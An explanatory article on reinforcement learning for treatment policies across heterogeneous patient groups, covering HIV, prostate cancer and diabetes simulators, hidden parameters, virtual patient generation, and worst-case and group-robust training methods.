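# Reinforcement learning for treatment policies across different patient groups: perturbed simulators and safety for new groups

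## Background: choosing treatments step by step for patients who respond differently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error what to do in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. Much of medicine also involves a series of decisions. A doctor treating a long illness chooses a dose, watches what happens and chooses again, and each choice affects what will still work months later. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews attempts to use reinforcement learning for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, cancer, epilepsy, blood sugar control and other problems. But two patients with the same diagnosis can respond differently to the same drug, and the doctor often cannot tell beforehand how a patient will respond.

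### One patient on a drug with rest periods

In advanced prostate cancer, for example, the drug abiraterone blocks the production of testosterone, which most of the tumour's cells need. A minority can do without it, so the drug does not harm them. If the patient takes abiraterone continuously, the sensitive cells die off, the resistant ones no longer have to compete with them for nutrients and space, and the tumour eventually grows back in a form that the drug cannot treat. In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) therefore gave 17 men the drug with rest periods, aiming to keep enough sensitive cells alive to limit the growth of the resistant ones. They stopped the drug once prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker of how much tumour there is) fell below half of its pretreatment value, and restarted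 it when PSA returned to the pretreatment value.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, modelled this treatment as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of decisions. The *state* is the patient's condition at a decision point, described here by the number of sensitive cells S and the number of resistant cells R. The *action* is the doctor's choice at each monthly visit to give or withhold abiraterone for the next 28 days. *Transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. Xie and colleagues compute next month's cell counts from a pair of differential equations, so one next state has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0; chance plays a larger part in most medical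 models. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. The patient earns 1 for every month that ends with the tumour less than 20% above its starting size, and nothing more once the tumour reaches that limit.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient reached that state. Under this assumption, a tumour with 1,900 sensitive and 100 resistant cells has the same future, given the same treatment, whether it has just shrunk or grown to that size.

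The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a course of treatment. With a course of at most 65 months, the return in this example is the number of months before the tumour progresses. Many other models shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, as in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026). The choices of γ and of reward both matter clinically. The commentary *ABC'S of AI* explains that a γ near 1 puts the weight on distant outcomes such as death, and a γ near 0 puts it on quick physiological improvement. The reward in the prostate example has no term for side effects, and a month on the drug counts as much as a month off it. Zhao gives a worse case, in which a hospital model that rewards short stays can end up rewarding premature discharge.

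A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next treatment based on what is known about the patient so far. One example is AT50, the rule that stops the drug when PSA falls to half its pretreatment level and restarts it when PSA returns to that level. Using AT50 requires knowing whether the patient is currently on treatment, because at 70% of the pretreatment PSA, a patient on a treatment course keeps taking the drug and a resting patient stays off it. Other policies could use the whole record of PSA values and past treatments, and there are far too many of them to write down and compare by hand.

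### How a program finds a policy

Reinforcement learning searches that space for a policy with a high return. Many of its methods work through a quantity Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation that the correct values satisfy:

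Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′

The value of resting this month is this month's reward plus the value of the best choice next month, given the state of the tumour by then. The program starts with poor estimates of these values, tries actions, observes the results and corrects the estimates until the two sides of this equation roughly agree. Because each estimate includes the value of later choices, it accounts for delayed benefits. The tumour grows during a rest, so a rule based only on next month's tumour size would never choose one. The benefit comes many months later, when the surviving sensitive cells have kept the resistant ones in check. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making the actions that led to high returns more likely.

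A program that always takes the action with the best current estimate might never find a better action, so it must sometimes *explore*, which means trying an action whose effect it has not yet learned.

A patient simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and produces the next state, so a researcher can put a simulated patient in any condition, try the drug, then go back and try no drug, all without risk to a real patient. A simulator also allows far more practice. Xie and colleagues train each policy for 2,000 rounds with 512 newly generated patients in each, just over a million in total, compared with 17 patients in the pilot study. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning also depend on being able to explore safely in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that beat champion human players of the racing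 game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation.

Most work on healthcare uses past records instead. The program cannot choose any actions, so it has to use records of what doctors did and what happened next to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. A 2025 study discussed in *ABC'S of AI* used this approach to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. The study used data from more than 14,000 patients, and its estimate of lives saved is a projection of what would have happened if the model had guided treatment.

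One problem with learning from records rather than a simulator is that doctors may rarely have done what the new policy recommends. Chi and colleagues measure this by dividing how often the best policy would meet each combination of state and action by how often that combination occurs in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If the best policy would spend 10% of its time in a combination that makes up 0.1% of the records, the largest ratio is at least 100. The amount of data their method needs grows in proportion to this ratio.

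The other problem is confounding. The sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the record only partly contains, as Zhao points out, so a drug that doctors reserve for desperate cases can look as if it kills people. More data of the same kind does not fix this. A simulator avoids both problems, but a policy learned in it is only as reliable as the simulator's equations and parameter values.

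### Why not learn on patients directly?

Early in training, a program's choices are close to guesses. Gazi and colleagues write that exploration on people is limited because it can harm them, burden them, or lead them to stop participating. Some trials do let a program learn on live users, but its actions are typically something like phone notifications, which do little damage when badly timed.

Even a schedule that experts design carefully can harm patients. *Inflammation, Coagulation and Cardiovascular Disease in HIV-Infected Individuals* describes the SMART trial, in which investigators randomly assigned 5,472 people with HIV to either continuous antiretroviral treatment or a rule with rest periods. Under that rule, patients stayed off the drugs until their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, fell below 250 per cubic millimetre, then took them until the count rose above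 350. This rule is a policy in the sense above, with two thresholds much like AT50's. In January 2006 the investigators stopped enrolment and advised everyone in the rest-period arm to restart treatment. The interruptions had raised the risk of death and of new illnesses, both AIDS-related and other, according to *Temporal trends of time to antiretroviral treatment initiation, interruption and modification*. Testing this one pair of thresholds took four years and thousands of volunteers, and a learning program goes through thousands of candidate rules, most of them worse than anything a doctor would propose.

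### The same measurements, different patients

In practice the doctor sees only PSA, not the full state that the example has so far assumed she knows. If both kinds of cell produce equal amounts of PSA, it tracks the total S + R but does not show the mix. She cannot even work out the tumour's size from the pretreatment reading, because nobody knows how much PSA each cell produces. A decision process is *partially observable* when the decision maker sees only part of the state or a noisy version of it.

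The mix of cells is only part of what she is missing. In the model that Xie and colleagues use, the resistant cells change at the rate

dR/dt = r × R × (1 − (αS + R)/κ)

where r is their growth rate, κ is the number of cells that the surroundings can support (10,000 in the model's units), and α measures how strongly each sensitive cell holds the resistant ones back. The sign of the bracket settles whether resistant cells multiply or die out. Take two men, each with 1,900 sensitive and 100 resistant cells. Patient A has α = 6, the value fitted to clinical data. His bracket is 1 − 11,500/10,000 = −0.15, and his resistant cells are shrinking. Patient B has α = 1, and his bracket is 1 − 2,000/10,000 = +0.8. Now suppose that long treatment wipes out the sensitive cells in both men. Each bracket becomes 0.99.

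That is very harmful for Patient A, because his resistant cells go from declining to growing almost unchecked. It changes little for Patient B, whose sensitive cells were doing little to suppress the resistant ones. The case for rest periods is therefore strong for A and weak for B, for whom a rest mainly gives the tumour time to grow. Both patients would have the same PSA on the day of the decision and nearly the same PSA for some time before, because α does not appear in the equation for sensitive cells, which make up 95% of both tumours.

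Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*, used a closely related model to systematically compare rest periods with continuous dosing at the maximum tolerated level. When sensitive and resistant cells competed on equal terms, rest periods always delayed progression if the tumour started above 60% of the size that its surroundings could support. Below 30%, whether rest periods helped depended on the threshold for pausing treatment, and for very small tumours with a relatively large resistant share, no threshold beat continuous dosing. Two equally small tumours can therefore need opposite treatments if their resistant shares differ, and Sun and colleagues note that this share is difficult to measure. The simulations, which used growth rates from laboratory experiments, show that ordinary competition between two kinds of cell is enough to change which treatment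 works better, but not how often this happens in men with cancer.

A *hidden parameter*, such as α or a cell death rate, is a number in the patient model that shapes the response to treatment but that the policy cannot observe. *Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez, 2016) writes the transition probabilities for patient b as T(s′ | s, a, θ_b), where θ_b stands for that patient's physiology and stays fixed during treatment. All patients share the same equations and differ only in θ. A follow-up, *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017), includes a toy example in which an agent moves around a square and a hidden switch determines whether the command "north" takes it up or down. The agent can learn the switch's setting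 only from the result of a move, because its position doesn't reveal it. For the same reason, a good treatment policy generally has to use the patient's history, including the response to earlier treatment.

### Groups, and patients from outside them

A *patient group* is a set of patients who share, or nearly share, the same hidden parameters. Chen, Song and Jordan (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, instead separate groups by the returns that policies achieve in them, so patients whose bodies work differently but who do equally well under every policy need not count as two groups. Pooling groups is risky under either definition. When Chen and colleagues fitted a single linear formula for the expected return to a large set of sepsis records, the distribution of errors had two peaks, at around −4 and +4, with the formula too high for one set of cases and too low for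 another. They interpreted the peaks as two sub-populations, which is plausible, but a formula that omits an important variable or a binary outcome such as survival could also produce two peaks.

Another problem arises when the patients change after training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the patients a policy was trained on and those it treats. (Chi and colleagues use the term for a separate problem, the gap between what doctors did in the records and what a new policy would do.) A new patient from the same population as the training patients is not a shift. His α may be new, but it falls within the range that population covers, and training on enough patients can prepare a policy for him. A shift occurs when the patient comes from a different population, such as another hospital's case mix or a group whose tumour cells compete less, or when a tumour develops a new form of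 resistance partway through treatment. *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about policies tuned to one standard patient model, which may do worse when the real patient differs from it.

*Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) changes the hidden parameters of an HIV simulator to create several patient groups. A good policy is already known for some of the groups, and then a new group arrives that may or may not resemble them. If it does, starting from a known group's policy could spare the new patients a long period of poor treatment. If it does not, that policy could be wrong for them, as AT50 might be for Patient B, and the first measurements might not reveal the problem. A doctor treating the new group needs to know when a policy that worked for the known groups is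 safe to use, and how much she can learn about the new patients before a mistake does harm. "Safe" might mean doing no worse than standard care or staying clear of some dangerous limit.

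## Simulated patient groups made by changing hidden parameters

Mu and colleagues built their patient groups from a mathematical model of HIV infection. Adams, Banks and colleagues developed the model in *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV* (2004) to search for drug schedules with planned rest periods, called structured treatment interruptions (STIs). Ernst, Stan and colleagues then used it in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (2006) to test whether reinforcement learning could find such schedules. The model has only six equations, so readers can trace what each hidden parameter does and see why a small change can make a good schedule useless.

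### The HIV simulator

Six numbers describe the patient's state, all per millilitre of blood. T₁ is the number of healthy CD4 cells and T₂ the number of healthy macrophages, another kind of immune cell that HIV infects. I₁ and I₂ are the infected cells of each kind, V is the number of free virus particles, and E is the number of killer T cells, which destroy infected cells. The CD4 cells follow two equations:

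dT₁/dt = λ₁ − d₁T₁ − (1 − ε₁)k₁VT₁

dI₁/dt = (1 − ε₁)k₁VT₁ − δI₁ − m₁EI₁

The body makes λ₁ = 10,000 new cells a day and loses 1% of the existing ones (d₁ = 0.01), so an uninfected person has a steady count of one million. New infections depend on virus meeting healthy cells, so the infection term multiplies VT₁ by the infection rate k₁. Each newly infected cell moves from the first equation to the second, where it either dies at rate δ or is destroyed by a killer cell (the term m₁EI₁). The first drug, a reverse transcriptase inhibitor with efficacy ε₁, prevents the virus from converting its RNA into DNA inside the cell.

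Macrophages follow the same pattern, with one extra parameter:

dT₂/dt = λ₂ − d₂T₂ − (1 − fε₁)k₂VT₂

dI₂/dt = (1 − fε₁)k₂VT₂ − δI₂ − m₂EI₂

The parameter f, between 0 and 1, reduces the first drug's effectiveness in macrophages. At the nominal value of f = 0.34, a drug that blocks 70% of infections in CD4 cells blocks only 24% in macrophages.

dV/dt = (1 − ε₂)Nδ(I₁ + I₂) − cV − [(1 − ε₁)ρ₁k₁T₁ + (1 − fε₁)ρ₂k₂T₂]V

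An infected cell produces N = 100 virus particles over its life. The second drug, a protease inhibitor with efficacy ε₂, disrupts the assembly of new particles. The body clears free virus at a rate of c = 13 a day, so an average particle lasts less than two hours. The term in square brackets subtracts the particles that enter cells, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the numbers of particles that enter each cell.

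The last equation describes the killer cells, with I short for I₁ + I₂:

dE/dt = λ_E + b_E × I/(I + K_b) × E − d_E × I/(I + K_d) × E − δ_E × E

A few killer cells appear each day regardless of infection (λ_E), and some die regardless of it at rate δ_E. Infected cells stimulate existing killer cells to multiply, up to a maximum rate b_E, but heavy infection also impairs them, up to a maximum rate d_E. The stimulation reaches half its maximum at 100 infected cells (K_b) and the impairment at 500 (K_d), so moderate infection strengthens the immune response but heavy infection weakens it.

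Every five days the policy chooses one of four treatments: both drugs, either one alone, or neither. A drug that is on has its full efficacy (ε₁ = 0.7, ε₂ = 0.3), and a drug that is off has none. Ernst and colleagues minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising this reward:

r = 1,000E − 0.1V − 20,000ε₁² − 2,000ε₂²

Without drugs, the nominal model has three steady states, in which none of the six numbers changes:

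| Per millilitre | Uninfected | Unhealthy | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy CD4 cells (T₁) | 1,000,000 | 163,573 | 967,839 |
| Healthy macrophages (T₂) | 3,198 | 5 | 621 |
| Infected CD4 cells (I₁) | 0 | 11,945 | 76 |
| Infected macrophages (I₂) | 0 | 46 | 6 |
| Free virus (V) | 0 | 63,919 | 415 |
| Killer cells (E) | 10 | 24 | 353,108 |

The "healthy" patient still has HIV, but the immune system controls it. Each step in that state adds about 353 million points to the return, while full treatment subtracts 9,980, so side effects barely affect the return. A policy gets a high return by raising the number of killer cells early and keeping it high.

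The uninfected state is unstable because one virus particle per millilitre is enough to send the patient to the unhealthy state. The other two states are stable, so the patient drifts back to them after a small disturbance. A stable state's *basin of attraction* is the set of conditions from which a patient drifts to that state, and Ernst and colleagues found a much smaller basin for the healthy state than for the unhealthy one. Treatment has to move the patient from the unhealthy basin to the healthy one, after which the drugs can stop. The policy they learned gives drugs, with some breaks, for about 380 days and then stops them permanently. They learned it from 300 simulated courses of treatment with the same parameters and starting state, so in effect all the data came from one patient.

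Adams and colleagues wanted a model with two stable outcomes because real patients had shown both. The "Berlin patient" interrupted treatment twice and then controlled the virus without drugs. In one study of six people who stopped treatment, three suppressed the virus for periods ranging from four months to more than 24 months, and the other three did not contain it.

### How small changes move the steady states

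The killer-cell equation shows when rest periods can work. With the nominal values, killer cells multiply only when there are between about 82 and 1,218 infected cells per millilitre. Below 82, the infection is too small to stimulate them, and above 1,218, impairment outweighs stimulation. The unhealthy state has almost 12,000 infected cells per millilitre, far above this range. A successful schedule has to bring infected cells into the range and keep them there long enough for killer cells to grow from 24 to several hundred thousand per millilitre. Killer cells can increase by at most about 3% a day, so this takes at least 280 days, which is consistent with the 380 days of treatment in the learned policy.

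Adams and colleagues also simulated a patient with a more responsive immune system by raising b_E from 0.3 to 0.4. The band then has no upper edge, so killer cells multiply whenever there are more than 43 infected cells. The unhealthy state no longer exists, and the immune system controls the virus without drugs. A much smaller increase would be enough, because by the same calculation the unhealthy state vanishes once b_E passes about 0.34. If b_E falls below about 0.257, the band closes completely. Killer cells then decline at every level of infection, no pattern of rests from treatment can build them up, and the virus returns whenever the drugs stop.

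A change of 15% either way in one parameter separates a patient who eventually recovers untreated, one who needs about a year of well-timed treatment, and one who needs drugs for life. A fixed schedule that ends on day 380 would not work for the third patient. A policy that uses all six numbers might continue treatment because the killer cells had not risen, but its training would not have prepared it for a patient in whom they never rise.

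When Adams and colleagues cut the infection rates k₁ and k₂ to a tenth of their nominal values, the uninfected state was the only physically meaningful stable state left. The first infected cell leads to about eight others in the nominal patient but only 0.85 at the reduced rates, so the infection dies out by itself.

Killian and colleagues (2017) perturb all of these parameters at once. They count 22, but two of them are the drug efficacies ε₁ and ε₂, which the treatment sets, so 20 describe the patient. For each new simulated patient, they add independent Gaussian noise of size 0.25 to every parameter, without specifying whether 0.25 is an absolute amount or a share of the parameter's value. A share seems more likely, because an absolute 0.25 would barely change λ₁, which is 10,000, and would make k₁, which is 0.0000008, negative about half the time. If the noise has a standard deviation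 of 25% of the nominal value, b_E alone would fall outside the range from 0.257 to 0.34 in more than half of all draws.

Killian and colleagues say they applied these changes "naively". They discarded patients whose simulation became unstable or physically impossible, and kept "well-behaved and controllable" ones. This filter may also have removed realistic patients. For example, a patient whose killer cells respond weakly is biologically possible but hard to control in this model, and a policy learned from known groups is likely to fail for such a patient.

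Every simulated patient also starts from the nominal patient's unhealthy state, whatever their own parameters. For most of them this is not a steady state, so their counts drift from the first day even without treatment, and the drift gives information about the hidden parameters. Real patients with a long-standing infection would already have settled at their own steady levels.

### Virtual adults, adolescents and children with diabetes

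The UVA/Padova simulator models type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin and the patient has to supply it. It computes blood glucose from meals and insulin doses. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, it has 13 differential equations and 36 physiological parameters for each virtual patient. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), which builds on the same family of models, the varying parameters affect sensitivity to insulin, absorption and clearance. The policy receives glucose readings, past meals and the insulin still active in the body, but not these parameters.

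The first version, from 2008, came with 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers drew them from a joint distribution of the parameters, which describes how the values vary individually and together. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019) explains that the developers generated the adults first, around a nominal insulin sensitivity, then the children with higher values and the adolescents with lower ones. Moving a policy from virtual adults to virtual adolescents therefore largely tests whether it works at lower insulin sensitivity. Real adolescents may also differ in ways this does not test, such as irregular meals and missed doses.

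### Three ways to choose the changes

Gevertz and Wares, in *Assessing the Role of Patient Generation Techniques in Virtual Clinical Trial Outcomes*, study how the method of making virtual patients affects trial results. The simplest method is to randomly vary the model's parameters around their nominal values, as Killian and colleagues did. *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy* does this with a model of bone marrow, multiplying each parameter by a factor between 1 − k and 1 + k. The factors come from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and draws once from each, so even a small sample covers the whole range.

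This method assumes that the nominal patient is a sensible centre, which is not certain for HIV. Ernst and colleagues describe the model as identified from clinical data, but Adams and colleagues took most of the values from two earlier modelling papers and mark only four as estimated from human data and two as estimated from macaque data. The method also usually assumes that the parameters vary independently. The chemotherapy paper defends this by pointing out that changing one of its parameters creates a system that no change in the others can reproduce. But parameters with different effects can still be correlated across patients, as height and weight are. Independent draws can therefore produce combinations that no patient has, and they make combinations that are common in real patients too rare. Scaling also can't change a parameter that is zero in the nominal model, so one of the bone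 marrow parameters is zero in every virtual patient.

A second approach fits the parameters to real patients. For example, Resalat and colleagues built an exercise simulator for type 1 diabetes. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, they generated its virtual population from data on 20 people, recorded during various meals and exercise sessions. They checked it by building a virtual twin of each person and comparing how long the twin and the person spent in the target glucose range. Another version draws parameter sets at random and keeps those that match measured data. *In silico clinical trials of BiTE expression by oncolytic viruses*, a cancer study, drew 250 million sets and kept those that reproduced the tumour growth of individual mice.

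Fitting assumes that the measurements are enough to determine the parameters. *Virtual Patients in Clinical Trials for Drug Development* warns that when data are limited, a broad range of values can match equally well. Some of these values may not describe any real patient, even though they reproduce the record perfectly. The other weakness is coverage, because twenty people who agreed to exercise for a study are unlikely to include the frailest patients. A check against twins of the same twenty people cannot show which kinds of patients are missing.

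The third approach sets wide parameter ranges based on what seems biologically possible, without reference to particular patients. Most of the effort then goes into discarding impossible results. The cancer model in *Using quantitative systems pharmacology modeling to optimize combination therapy* excludes virtual patients whose tumours never reach the size they should have before treatment, and screens the rest on tumour diameter and immune cell measurements. *Mathematical modeling of antihypertensive therapy* reports that this becomes impractical for a large model because so many draws fail. Its model has 57 inputs and 54 outputs. If each output had an independent 90% chance of falling in its plausible range, only about one draw in 300 would pass on all 54.

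A simulated patient can pass every check and still be impossible in some way that nobody checked. The simulated population can also leave out real patients if the ranges are too narrow or the checks reject anything unusual. The ranges give little information about how common each kind of patient is. If researchers sample evenly from them, extreme patients are as common as typical ones, so the average result can't be used to predict the average in a clinic. Wide ranges are still the best of the three for finding patients whom a policy might harm, but researchers need a population fitted to data to estimate how many such patients there are.

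### Noise, change over time and faulty equations

A patient's course can differ from the simulator's prediction for reasons other than a different hidden parameter. *High-performance Uncertainty Quantification in Large-scale Virtual Clinical Trials of Closed-loop Diabetes Treatment* (2022), which describes a trial with a million virtual patients, lists uncertain parameters, unmodelled physiology, uncertainty about meals and exercise, and noisy sensors as separate things to simulate.

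Measurement noise changes the reading but doesn't affect the patient's body unless someone acts on the reading. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, whereas a different parameter value continues to move the patient's course away from the prediction. Noise and parameter differences are harder to tell apart when the data are poor. Ernst and colleagues point out that tests could not distinguish healthy from infected CD4 cells in real patients, and that patients don't always take the drugs as prescribed. In the records, a week of missed doses can look much like a weak response to the drug.

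The hidden-parameter model assumes that a patient's parameters stay fixed during treatment, but Adams and colleagues allow that some may change with time or with the patient's health. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. The 2017 version added daily changes in insulin sensitivity, the dawn phenomenon (a rise in glucose in the early morning) and a model of sensor noise. With these changes, a policy's estimate of a patient's insulin sensitivity could be correct at breakfast but wrong by dinner.

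*Structural error* is a fault in a simulator's equations. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) corrected this by changing how insulin acts when glucose is low and by adding glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. All 300 virtual patients had shared the fault, and generating more patients from the same equations would not have removed it.

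The HIV simulator has a similar gap. Adams and colleagues note that HIV mutates into resistant strains, but their model contains only one kind of virus. A researcher can imitate resistance by lowering ε₁, but then the drug is weak from the first day. No setting of the 20 parameters makes a resistant strain appear partway through treatment, so the simulator does not penalize a schedule that encourages resistance. The model also omits the other illnesses that became more common during treatment interruptions in the SMART trial.

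Fitting parameters to data can hide such a fault. If the virus rebounds in a real patient because a resistant strain has taken over, the six equations can be fitted to the rebound only by adjusting something else, perhaps by raising the infection rate k₁. The fitted model may match the data well but still predict the wrong response to the next drug.

### Two patients who differ under only one drug

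Even with correct equations and perfect measurements, a doctor may be unable to tell which group a patient belongs to. For example, two HIV patients, C and D, might start in the same state and differ only in f. The reverse transcriptase inhibitor works as well in C's macrophages as in C's CD4 cells (f = 1), but does nothing in D's macrophages (f = 0). In the equations, f appears only multiplied by ε₁, which is zero when that drug is off. Without drugs, or on the protease inhibitor alone, all six numbers therefore follow the same course in both patients, however long the doctor watches. Once both patients take the reverse transcriptase inhibitor, the infection rate in C's macrophages falls to 30% of its untreated value, while the rate in D's does not fall.

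C and D are in different groups if hidden parameters define the group. Chen and colleagues prefer to define groups by the returns that policies achieve, and under that definition, whether C and D belong together depends on which policies are considered. Every policy that avoids the reverse transcriptase inhibitor has the same return in both patients, but a policy that uses it generally has different returns. Defining a group relative to the treatments that a policy may choose is more useful. C and D are then one group for a policy limited to the protease inhibitor, and pooling their data does no harm. They are two groups if the policy may use either drug, and a doctor whose records cover only the protease inhibitor cannot tell which group a new patient belongs to. More such records would not help, because every value of f from 0 to 1 fits them equally well.

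A short trial of the other drug in the unhealthy state might not distinguish C from D either. Only 46 of the 11,991 infected cells in that state are macrophages, so a difference confined to them barely shows in the totals. In someone newly infected, whose macrophages are still intact, they account for almost 30% of new infections. The difference between C and D would therefore emerge later, after treatment had lowered the virus and the macrophages had begun to recover.

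## Training one policy for a varied population

A doctor who cannot yet tell patient C from patient D still has to prescribe something. One option is to train a single policy in advance on simulated patients from many groups and use it for everyone. That policy may do well in one group and badly in another, so its developers must decide how much weight to give each group's results.

### The average and the worst case

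Let J(π, g) be the expected return of policy π in group g, and w_g the share of patients who belong to that group. *Average-case training* chooses the policy with the best mean return:

maximise over π: the sum over all groups g of w_g × J(π, g)

*Worst-case training* chooses the policy whose return is best in the group that does worst under it:

maximise over π: the minimum over g in U of J(π, g)

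U is the *uncertainty set*, the collection of groups, or of possible patient dynamics, against which training protects. The two rules can disagree even in a very small example:

| | Group A (90% of patients) | Group B (10%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 10 | −20 | 7.0 | −20 |
| Treatment Y | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |

X has the better average and Y the better worst case. Comparing the averages, however, relies on an accurate estimate of each group's share of patients. Y also has the better average once group B makes up more than one patient in nine, so a hospital with slightly more group B patients than the simulator assumes should prefer Y. Worst-case training ignores the shares. It would choose Y even if only one patient in a million were in group B, although everyone in group A would lose 3 points.

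Worst-case training also stops being useful when some group does badly whatever the doctor does. If a third group gets −30 under both treatments, X and Y have the same worst-case return, −30, although X is still far worse for B. One fix is to score each group by its *regret*, the gap between the return it gets and the best return it could have had. The largest regret is 24 under X and 3 under Y, so Y is again the better choice.

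All of this assumes every patient stays on one treatment. A policy with memory could start everyone on Y and move patients to X once their response shows they belong to group A. If they switch early, group A gets nearly 10, group B still gets 4, and the same policy is best by both rules. So how much a cautious policy gives up depends partly on how soon a patient's response identifies their group.

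In a simulator, average-case training usually means drawing new patients for each round and adjusting the policy to raise their mean return. Roboticists call this *domain randomisation* and have used it to move neural networks from simulation to the real world. The researchers' sampling distribution then determines the weights w_g, and it may not match the mix of patients in any clinic.

### A game against an adversary

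A *robust Markov decision process* applies the worst-case rule to the transition probabilities. In the version that Chi and colleagues describe, the uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities within a distance σ of the nominal ones, P⁰. One common distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a drug leads to remission, worth 100 points, with probability 0.8 and to relapse, worth 20, with probability 0.2. Its nominal value is 84. With σ = 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of probability from remission to relapse, and the value falls to 76.

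The equation for Q changes in one place. The lowest expected value in the set replaces the ordinary expected value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the lowest expected value of max Q(s′, a′) under any probabilities within σ of P⁰(· | s, a)

Researchers think of this as a game in which the policy picks a treatment and an *adversary* picks whichever dynamics in the set lower the return most. Chi and colleagues report that with total variation as the distance, training against the adversary takes no more simulated samples than ordinary training, and sometimes fewer. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it should in theory take about a tenth as many. With χ² divergence, another common distance, the robust problem can be much harder than the ordinary one.

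In this equation the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, so it does not have to stick with one patient. This property, called *rectangularity*, lets the program solve the problem one step at a time, but it also changes the worst case. If a two-month treatment works for group E only in the first month and for group F only in the second, every real patient gets one good month. An adversary that can switch groups between months uses F's dynamics in the first month and E's in the second, so its patient gets no good months.

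Switching is sometimes realistic, because tumours develop new resistance during treatment and insulin sensitivity changes over a day. The adversary could also keep the dynamics fixed, so the worst-case return is a lower bound for every patient in the set whose dynamics don't change, though it may be far below what any real patient would get. Switching also makes memory less useful, since last month's response is a poor guide to this month's if the dynamics can change in between. A policy trained this way may therefore be more cautious than necessary with patients whose hidden parameters stay fixed.

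### Building the set from several hospitals

σ is hard to choose because nobody knows how far the next hospital's patients are from the nominal ones. In *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid the choice by building the uncertainty set from the populations they have data on. They call each population, such as a hospital's patients, a source.

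A list of features describes each combination of patient state and treatment, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. All sources share the features, but each has its own expected reward and its own distribution of next states for every feature. The adversary picks a source, or a blend of sources, separately for each feature and each stage of treatment. It can pick the same source every time, so the set of models it can form includes every source. A policy's worst-case return over that set is therefore never higher than its return in any one source.

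The set also contains hypothetical hospitals that match no real one. Suppose a patient is an equal blend of two features. The first is worth 10 points in hospital 1 and 4 in hospital 2, and the second is worth 4 in hospital 1 and 10 in hospital 2. The patient would get 7 in either hospital, but the adversary can combine the lower value of each feature, which makes the worst case 4.

Their algorithm, group-robust pessimistic value iteration, learns from past records and works backwards from the last treatment stage. At each stage it fits a separate regression for each source to estimate the value of each feature, then keeps the lowest estimate for each feature. It subtracts a penalty, which is larger for features that are rare in the records of at least one source, and chooses the treatment with the highest value after the penalty before moving back a stage. Taking the minimum guards against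 differences between the sources, while the penalty makes the algorithm less likely to choose a treatment that looks good only because few patients have received it.

One simulation shows why the penalty is needed. It has four sources and three treatments, one of which works 85% of the time in three sources and 45% of the time in the fourth. Only ten patients per source receive that treatment. Without the penalty, the algorithm keeps making serious mistakes even when the smallest source has 30,010 records, because the fourth source still has only ten noisy observations of that treatment. With a large enough penalty, the error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

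The theory requires the features to be known in advance and the linear description to be correct. It also requires every source's records to cover the features that the best robust policy would encounter, whichever dynamics in the set turned out to be true. Records from a hospital that has never used one of the drugs the policy would use don't meet this requirement. The bound on the remaining error depends mainly on the smallest source, so halving the bound takes about four times as many records from that source, and more records from the large hospitals barely help. Small hospitals can be pooled with similar ones, but this adds an error term for the differences between them.

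Xu and colleagues then applied the method to records of 5,700 people with multiple sclerosis. The records came from two health systems, and splitting the larger one at its median age of 42 gave three sources. Every six months for two years, the policy chose no disease-modifying drug, a standard one or a high-efficacy one. The reward was 1 for a patient with no disability and 0 for the highest score on an eight-point scale, so the best possible return was 4. In the source where it did worst, the robust policy had an estimated return of 3.20. The best of four alternatives had 3.15, and a policy trained on all the records pooled had 3.02.

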